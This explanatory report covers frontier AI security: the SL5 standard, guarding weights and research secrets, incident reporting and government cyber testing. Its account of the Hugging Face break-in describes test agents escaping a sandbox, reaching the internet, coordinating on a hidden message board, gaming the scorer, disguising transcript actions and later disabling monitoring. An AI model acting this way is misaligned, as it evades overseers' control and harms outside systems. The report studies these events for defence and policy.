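RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. The June update has 43 controls in 10 families. The team wrote it as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a developer that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

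The draft covers only part of what SL5 requires. It focuses on facilities, hardware and workforce because a developer cannot get these quickly once it realises it needs them.

**Facilities.** The draft borrows from the US rules for rooms where staff handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier around such a room. It has no wireless devices, and it has windows only where safety codes require them. Shielding stops eavesdroppers from picking up radio signals from the computers inside. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

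An AI chip should protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around it or has physical possession of the chip. Manufacturers have to design this protection before production begins, so a developer must negotiate for it years ahead. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and because commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

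Every position has one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Those at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth must also give notice of travel. Those at the top level accept restrictions that continue after their employment ends. Only they may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Two people, one of them from the top level, must approve any operation on the weights.

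The draft calls for new screening every 13 months at the top level, whereas RAND's SL3 benchmark is every six months, but it adds intensive monitoring in between. The larger weakness is that a private company can't investigate people as a government can. The draft's forms are modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearances, but the vetting relies only on records that companies may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest vetting feasible in the private sector and leave open whether it is strong enough. If it isn't, developers would need classified contracts, intelligence from the government or new laws. Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent for special rules on screening staff.

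The network design is meant to let research continue. The weights stay in small enclaves that run only tested and signed code, while researchers and AI systems can try out new code elsewhere on the isolated network. But each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and data above its output limit may leave only on encrypted drives. A developer that trains one model across several sites might have to carry updates between them every day or stop training that way. The team is still looking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to use instead.

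The draft also counts a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a possible insider that could sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. It leaves specific defences against such models to later versions. Many of the same barriers would hinder both human and AI insiders, but requiring two people to be present does little if both rely on the same AI system to check the code.

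### Why research secrets are harder to guard

A developer's secrets also include better ways to prepare data and to train and run models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of these insights could match the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

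Stolen weights give a thief one working model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief also has chips, data and skilled engineers. A well-equipped state might therefore value the method more, while a criminal group might prefer the weights, or sell the method to someone who can use it.

The output limit that protects weights offers almost no protection for research secrets. A training method that fills 50,000 lines of code, or about two megabytes, would take five hours to leave the server at 400 kilobytes an hour. Many insights are far smaller, and a researcher can explain some of them in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

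More people need to know research secrets than need access to model weights. Engineers can use a model without reading its weights, but they can't implement a training method without understanding it. The method ends up in code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of people who later join a competitor. RAND's second report lists 44 attack vectors, including six new ones that are specific to research secrets. Among these six are drawing information out of employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and getting information from former staff.

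The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what they need for their job. At the second of five levels for protecting insights, teams avoid sharing sensitive work widely. The third level introduces formal compartments with access lists, and the fourth separates them with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers do all the work at approved sites, where some might live, and the developer restricts their travel.

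These rules could harm the research they are meant to protect, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. An internal coding assistant can also reveal information across compartments unless, like the e-mail assistant, it can access only what its user is allowed to see.

The 20 participants considered leaks through people the most important threat, but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Most of those with a background in intelligence thought these measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cyber security doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost. Twenty experts cannot settle this disagreement, and each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each developer to decide which secrets to protect and how strongly. A developer that thinks attackers are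 more interested in its weights than its insights could reasonably aim for the fourth level for the weights and only the second for the insights.

### What developers have promised

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards, including protection against theft of the weights, if a model reached a certain level of ability. It also promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

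Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendation is security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could either replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

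Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its present "ASL-3" protections, but does not itself promise SL4. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's own scale of AI safety levels and is different from RAND's SL3. For models that automate research, Anthropic also plans ambitious security projects against the best-resourced attackers, and wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It recommends that developers guard against every insider, including the chief executive.

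Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may only let companies with weaker protections take the lead. This is a reasonable objection to a unilateral pause but a less persuasive one to stronger security, because a developer can keep training models while it restricts access to the weights, although stricter levels do slow its work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the mention of SL4 and the attention to insiders, but argues that Anthropic should be trying very hard to do at least what it wants everyone to do.

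Nevo, an outside critic, describes what Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised by 2025. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone to cause mass casualties, so its plan would not cover attacks by insiders or organised criminals. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This is one critic's account of older policies, and either company's promises may have changed by the end of 2026. A developer's defences may also be stronger than its public commitments.

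Other outside judgements cover the whole industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of the measures at the lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice below SL5. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, as did a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but taking part did not commit their companies to anything. Customers and governments cannot tell from any of this which level a particular developer has reached. Outsiders would have to test its defences to find out.

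### What the higher levels cost

For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A developer with 3,000 employees would need 150. At least one member should have direct experience of attacks by capable states. RAND drew this benchmark from expert advice, and it does not show how many security staff any developer employs.

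Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres for SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. The estimate combines the extra cost of security with the cost of the computers, which developers would buy anyway, so it is of little use for working out what a developer would save by stopping at SL4. Nevo gives no figure for what developers spend on security today.

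Lost research time may matter more to a developer than money. A rough calculation shows when the loss is worth it. Suppose stricter security slows research by a fraction *s* over a year, lowers the chance of a theft in that year by *d*, and a theft would cost the developer *M* months of its lead over a rival. Counting only the lead, the measures pay off if

*d* × *M* > 12 × *s*.

If the measures lower the chance of theft by 30 percentage points and a theft would set the developer back six months, they save 1.8 months on average. The developer comes out ahead if the measures slow its work by 10%, which loses 1.2 months, but not if they slow it by 20%, which loses 2.4. Nobody has reliable values for *s* or *d*, and RAND's experts differed widely on both the benefits and the costs of the strictest measures.

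### Whether SL5 is attainable and worth the delay

Sceptics can point to organisations that took security seriously and still lost secrets. RAND's examples include US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. The SL5 draft also requires developers to screen all outside data for material that could poison or manipulate a model, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. An imperfect defence can still be useful. If it forces a state to spend $1 billion and several years on one theft, the state can carry out only a few, and the model may be out of date by the time the theft succeeds.

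Another objection is that stealing the best closed models gains a thief only a few months if open-weight models, which anyone can download, match them in that time. In the calculation above, *M* would then fall from six months to perhaps three. The same measures would save 0.9 months but lose 1.2, so the developer should not adopt them. Research secrets can lose value in a similar way. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to leading US models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to advances in its algorithms. A rival that can find such improvements itself has less reason to steal them.

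The objection is strong for a model whose abilities will soon be public. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has released its weights. The objection is weaker when an attacker wants to plant a backdoor in a model that hospitals or armed forces use, because a downloadable rival does nothing to prevent that. The calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders, which could be large if a thief gets a model that can help design weapons several months before anyone has prepared for it. A few months could also matter more once AI does most AI research, since at double the usual pace, six months would bring a year's worth of progress.

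Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for automated research. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, but their own target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks SL5 will probably come too late without a special effort.

The task force and Nevo therefore recommend preparing for SL5 without adopting it yet. A developer would reserve suitable buildings, order chips with the right features and begin vetting staff, while its researchers carry on much as before. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Preparing this way avoids most of the delay to research, though not the capital cost, and it makes sense even for a developer that doubts it will ever need SL5. SL3 is more urgent, because an insider could act at any time and without a state's backing.

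Preparation helps only if the developer makes the switch before a theft, since nobody can take back copied weights. Competitors will still be racing when the switch is due, and the developer will have good commercial reasons to wait another quarter. It can guard against this by writing down in advance which test result or intelligence warning starts the six months, and by giving that decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on the next model.

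## Reporting incidents and sharing vulnerabilities between organisations

When a developer's model weights leak, or a firm's AI assistant sends out customer records, the organisation soon needs help from outside. Suppliers hold some of the logs, customers need to change their passwords, and other firms may run the same vulnerable software. Whoever leads the response has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to disclose.

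### From discovery to publication

If an employee notices that the e-mail assistant has sent one customer's order history to a stranger, the response follows the same steps as for any other breach. But most of those steps are carried out differently when the cause is a model's behaviour.

| Step | Ordinary software flaw | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Repeat the attack and watch the code fail | Repeat it many times, because the model may comply only occasionally |
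| Contain | Block the attacker and disconnect the affected computer | Withdraw permissions wherever the same model runs |
| Preserve evidence | Copy disks and logs | Also save the prompts, the model version, its actions and any written reasoning |
| Notify those affected | Tell customers whose data leaked | Also tell the owners of any outside system the model entered |
| Notify authorities | Tell the police or a privacy regulator | Also check whether a law on AI incidents applies |
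| Fix | Install a patch | Limit what the model can reach, then retrain or replace it |
| Publish | Name the flaw and the corrected version | Describe the conditions in which the behaviour appeared |

The steps in responding to an incident overlap and can conflict. Deleting an agent's workspace stops the agent but may destroy the record of what it did. A firm that rents its model should ask the supplier to keep the version involved, since the supplier might otherwise retire it before anyone has reproduced the problem. Firms should tell customers early about an incident if the customers can protect themselves, for instance by changing a password, even if the investigation will continue for weeks.

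### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but agents exploited an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages, reached the internet, and used credentials other people had left exposed there.

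Hugging Face, the victim, first described the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline. Together, the two documents show who knew what and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
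| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package service, rebuilds it and reports a flaw to its maker, JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
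| 19 July | Another alert shows OpenAI that agents are attacking its internal systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in files the agents saved, and the two companies work out that they are investigating the same event |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, while ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said the company did not know about the attack until it was over. The timeline largely reconciles the two accounts. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face had published, but the alarm was about a different set of attacks.

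Detection worked in the earlier alarms. On 27 June the responders found both the message board and the test that had produced it. Eight days later OpenAI treated the takeover of the package service as a security flaw, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing within two days. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Patching the flaw was the right response to it, but the agents were still just as inclined to look for another, and they were back on the internet on 8 July.

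Hugging Face used language models to spot the intrusion and to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone analysing an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, but a firm that applies during an attack may not get access in time.

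### Sorting out who was at fault

Several parties had something to fix. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, escaping through a flaw in JFrog's software and entering Hugging Face through weaknesses in its data processing. Users had left credentials in public places. The agents also worked from a customer's program on the cloud service Modal, although Modal's own platform was not compromised.

First accounts of such incidents are often wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its detailed reconstruction of 27 July three days later. The revision clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests, and that an unknown third party had deployed the program on Modal under the name of a different test, CyberGym. Until then, readers could have blamed researchers whose software did not contain the weakness. Dubach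 thinks the first notice, which left open whether the attack had affected customers and partners, had the right degree of certainty.

OpenAI's list of people to notify also grew. By 28 July it had found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data. It said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. Usually only the owner of the system that caused the harm can draw up such a list, because the owner of each outside service sees only their own part of the incident.

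The e-mail assistant would raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a leak involves the firm's permissions, the supplier's model and a third company's calendar plug-in, each of the three can truthfully say that the others could have prevented it. The contracts should specify who coordinates the response, how long each party keeps its logs and who speaks to customers. Otherwise, the plug-in's maker might delete the logs under its normal 30-day schedule while the other two are still disputing responsibility.

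### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

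The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR found that the models seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, which corrected OpenAI's July announcement that they were after test solutions.

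| METR could | METR could not |
|---|---|
| Read the agents' reasoning without redactions | Run the research model that led the attack |
| Question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth | Search OpenAI's infrastructure directly |
| Ask for more data, and get it | Assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs |
| Study the period up to 13 July | Study the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |

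OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident, a sensible containment step that also prevented METR from reproducing the behaviour. The terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information from the report. For example, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

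The evidence had weaknesses. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions because they believed the scorer would read the record. The cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, but found no sign that it lied.

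The findings on numbers and coordination are fairly reliable, because METR could trace sampled messages back to the agents that wrote them. The investigation reveals much less about why OpenAI let the tests continue. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

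### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off its research systems' internet access. Over the following nine days it shut down the research model and related models. It then expanded a system in which AI monitors read models' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape. OpenAI aims for the system to alert staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts wake someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot show within half an hour that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop a test.

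OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible, but it was made with hindsight. Monitoring can also fail under attack. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the complaint quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The new rule about pausing may matter more than the monitors. On 27 June, a person received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the test continue. The new rule would have required that person to stop the test unless they could prove the alert was false.

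### California's lawsuit

In August, 15 state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to keep all materials about the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. The complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

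Bonta alleges under the state's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and let its agents enter other people's systems. He also calls the unsafe testing a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's conduct and the surrender of any profits from that conduct, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count many more, such as one per misleading statement, but the orders and the loss of profits are probably the larger threat.

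OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though those cases need not have been attacks on anyone. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Those disclosures make it less fair to single out OpenAI, but if every lab knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

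OpenAI's own timeline supports Bonta's accusation that the company missed warning signs. In its defence, OpenAI can say that it fixed the known flaws before resuming testing, and that agents had never carried out an attack on this scale before. No court has ruled on any of this.

### When the finder is an AI

The agents had found real flaws in JFrog's software, and JFrog needed to know about them. Security researchers normally handle this through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maintainer prepares a patch, and both publish on an agreed date. If the maintainer does nothing, the finder may publish after a deadline, often 90 days.

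The procedure assumes that the finder is a person who can keep a secret and choose to report. OpenAI's agents posted flaws and stolen credentials on their message board, where other agents picked them up. OpenAI told JFrog only after its staff had worked out what the agents were doing. A developer that tests models on real software should therefore have people or programs search the transcripts for new flaws, because the developer has each of these flaws in its possession and has not reported it. It should also guard those transcripts as carefully as it would a working attack.

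Secrecy can break down even when people use AI to search deliberately for flaws. For example, researchers could use a model to find a critical flaw in a programming language that many websites depend on, and word could leak before the maintainers have a patch.

A leak about an unpatched vulnerability is more dangerous than it used to be, even if it contains no details. Someone who learns that a programming language has a critical flaw can set an AI model to search the same code researchers searched. Maintainers then have to choose between releasing a patch before fully testing it and leaving sites exposed for longer. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw.

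If the leak is public, website owners can at least limit access to their sites until the patch arrives, but if only criminals learn of the vulnerability, the owners have no reason to take precautions.

### Repair is slower than discovery

A model can write a vulnerability report in minutes, but a person usually needs much longer to fix the flaw. The software's maintainer has to check that the flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and persuade users to install it. Volunteers often maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Gold (2026) notes in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that these volunteers might not have the money and time to secure the software.

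If a project receives 20 valid reports a month and can fix five, its backlog grows by 15 a month. Under a 90-day disclosure deadline, about 15 flaws a month would soon become public without a patch. Extending the deadline would keep them secret for longer, but the backlog would keep growing, and so would the chance that an attacker will use a model to find the same flaws. The project needs either to fix more flaws or to receive fewer reports, with the most dangerous flaws reported first.

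People who find flaws can reduce maintainers' work by checking each flaw before reporting it, combining duplicates, and attaching a tested patch. An AI developer with a very capable model could also pay maintainers for their time, or send reports only as fast as a project can handle them. Delaying reports is risky if attackers have similar models, so it suits minor flaws better than critical ones.

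### The clearinghouse

The US government has tried to organise this work centrally. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws so that participants don't duplicate work. It is also to confirm that the flaws are real and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

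The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. An official quoted by Gold said that engineers from industry and government were working together to rank and fix flaws, but the White House would not name the companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the clearinghouse mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. The administration had not yet said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

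In August, CISA opened Gold Eagle, a new channel for vulnerability reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle checks the reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to connect people who find vulnerabilities with software makers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle is meant to deliver confirmed findings faster to software makers, agencies and infrastructure operators.

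Removing duplicates is useful when several researchers use the same model on the same code, because a maintainer who gets one checked report instead of six has more time to write the patch. But patches still depend mostly on the maintainers, and the order provided no new funding. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That expectation is reasonable, since the programme can sort reports but cannot compel repairs.

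Senator Mark Warner objected in June that a purely voluntary scheme would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Firms considering taking part have a more immediate concern about what happens to the information they hand over. Mondaq advises them to check how each scheme handles liability and confidentiality before they join.

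### Whether to require incident reports

OpenAI told the public about the break-in one day after it made the connection, and it may have had no duty to tell the state. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the law has four categories of incident, which New York and Illinois define in the same way. Three require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

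A deputy director of California's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR's evidence of disguised transcripts, published 16 days later, strengthens the case that the agents used deception. The requirement of catastrophic risk remains hard to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

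The state would have learned little even from a report that met every condition. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public learned far more from OpenAI's and METR's voluntary reports. But under a voluntary system companies choose what to publish, and KQED points out in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that silence from other developers does not show that they had no similar incidents.

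Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that change what governments know about the risks, even if nobody has been harmed. These could include unexpected abilities, failed safeguards or loss of control over an unreleased model. A company would send a short notice immediately and the details after it had dealt with the emergency. The agency receiving the reports could update the rules and demand further information.

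A wider reporting duty might have revealed the warning signs at OpenAI, depending on which of them triggered the deadline. With a 15-day deadline, a report on the events of 26 May would have been due on 10 June, a month before the break-in. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and one on the takeover of 5 July only on 20 July. The agency would also have needed staff who could see why an improvised message board mattered, which OpenAI's own leaders had failed to see. The internal rule to stop a test after an unexplained escape would have worked faster than any of these reports.

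Liability is one reason for companies to resist. In Bonta's suit, OpenAI's own count of lost agents is now part of the case against it, and a general counsel at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count. Lawmakers could respond by barring the use of a prompt, honest report as evidence of fault, while leaving investigators free to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Full immunity would go too far, since a company could then escape responsibility for reckless testing by reporting it. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a duty applies only to companies that carry out risk assessments, some will assess less, so they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments.

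Trade secrets are a weaker objection to reporting an incident than to giving investigators the model or its training data. METR described the whole attack without publishing OpenAI's training methods, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* already offers a confidential channel for reports. When investigators need the model or data, access on the company's premises, as METR had, protects secrets better than sending copies to an agency.

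A central store of information also attracts attackers. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) raises this risk for the model details and threat data that the order would gather in federal systems. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports unauthorised access in November to some systems of the department's financial-crime unit. The article mentions no connection with Gold Eagle.

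This objection applies much more to unpatched flaws than to incident reports. An agency can learn that agents escaped from a test, how long they were loose and whom they affected without receiving anything an attacker could reuse. The clearinghouse needs enough detail about a flaw to recognise duplicates and contact the right maintainer, but it could leave the working attack code with the finder and delete its own copy of the details once a patch is out. Anyone who broke in would then get the details of flaws still waiting for a fix, so the store becomes more valuable to steal as maintainers fall further behind.

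## Testing advanced models inside government before release

Officials who test a model before its release can learn what an attacker could do with it while the developer still has time to strengthen safeguards, delay the launch or warn defenders. Incident reports reach a government only after something has gone wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's model-testing and research body, and CAISI, its US counterpart, have tested models before release since 2024.

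### From access agreement to release

A government evaluation starts with an agreement, because an unreleased model runs on its developer's computers and officials usually have no right to use it. The agreement should specify which version the testers get, how they will protect it and what they may publish. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary.

The version of a model that officials test determines what they can measure. The public version refuses many requests for help with hacking, so if it fails a test, officials cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or refused to help. Testers therefore often ask for a version with fewer safeguards, which also better shows what a thief could do with stolen weights.

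Test tasks range from short questions to attacks on whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. UK AISI found that agents' measured ability changes when they can use more computing power. In July 2026 the institute also reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a success.

The table shows how these choices looked in the institute's best-known test, which it published on 1 December 2026.

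| Stage | What the parties must settle | UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether testers get the model before customers do | OpenAI provided a version from before the launch |
| Version | Which safeguards stay on | No cyber safeguards |
| Task | What counts as success | Taking over part of a simulated company network |
| Setting | How to keep the model inside the test | No internet, and separate monitoring of the model's actions |
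| Report | Who learns the results, and when | The prime minister before publication, then the public, two weeks after the launch |
| Effect on release | What the developer changes | Tighter safeguards at launch, though the test's part in that is unclear |

### A network with no planted way in

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small, weakly defended network with a weakness planted for models to find. AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on it.

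Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its defences, which include signed or encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on each computer and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and computers, one each for corporate work, management and research.

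Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no login for the company's network. The institute told it to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research group and gave it no hints. An attacker can use this scrambled password to log in without knowing the original.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
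| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier ranges.

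UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some news reports contrasted GPT-6.2 Astra's five hours with the five months that people had needed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months were spent building the network, so the contrast doesn't show how well human attackers would have done.

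### What the result means for a real company

To repeat this against a real company, an attacker would need a model that will cooperate, a foothold inside the network, enough time before defenders respond, and the skill to take over the network from there. Zero Energy tested only the last of these.

The models were meant to start by breaking into outward-facing computers. An error in the range's router let them skip this step by disguising their connections as internal ones and reaching protected systems directly. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The next version of the range will test starting from outside the network and starting from inside it separately.

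The range also had no security team. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would have been plenty of time for a team monitoring the network around the clock to notice something and disconnect computers. The test cannot show whether a team would have noticed, or whether the model would have moved more quietly if one had been watching.

If an attacker had an even chance of getting past each of the first three obstacles and always got past the fourth, the whole attack would work one time in eight. Assuming certain success at the fourth is slightly generous, since twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. If the attacker could use an equally capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards, the first obstacle would disappear and the chance of success would rise to one in four. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models to reach this level during 2027,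 because they trail the best closed ones by four to six months.

The $168 therefore covers one stage of an attack, but it is still a very low price. An amateur with up to $1,000, RAND's weakest class of attacker, could pay for almost six median runs. The cost would have done little to keep such a person out of a network like this one, so protection has to come from the other three obstacles.

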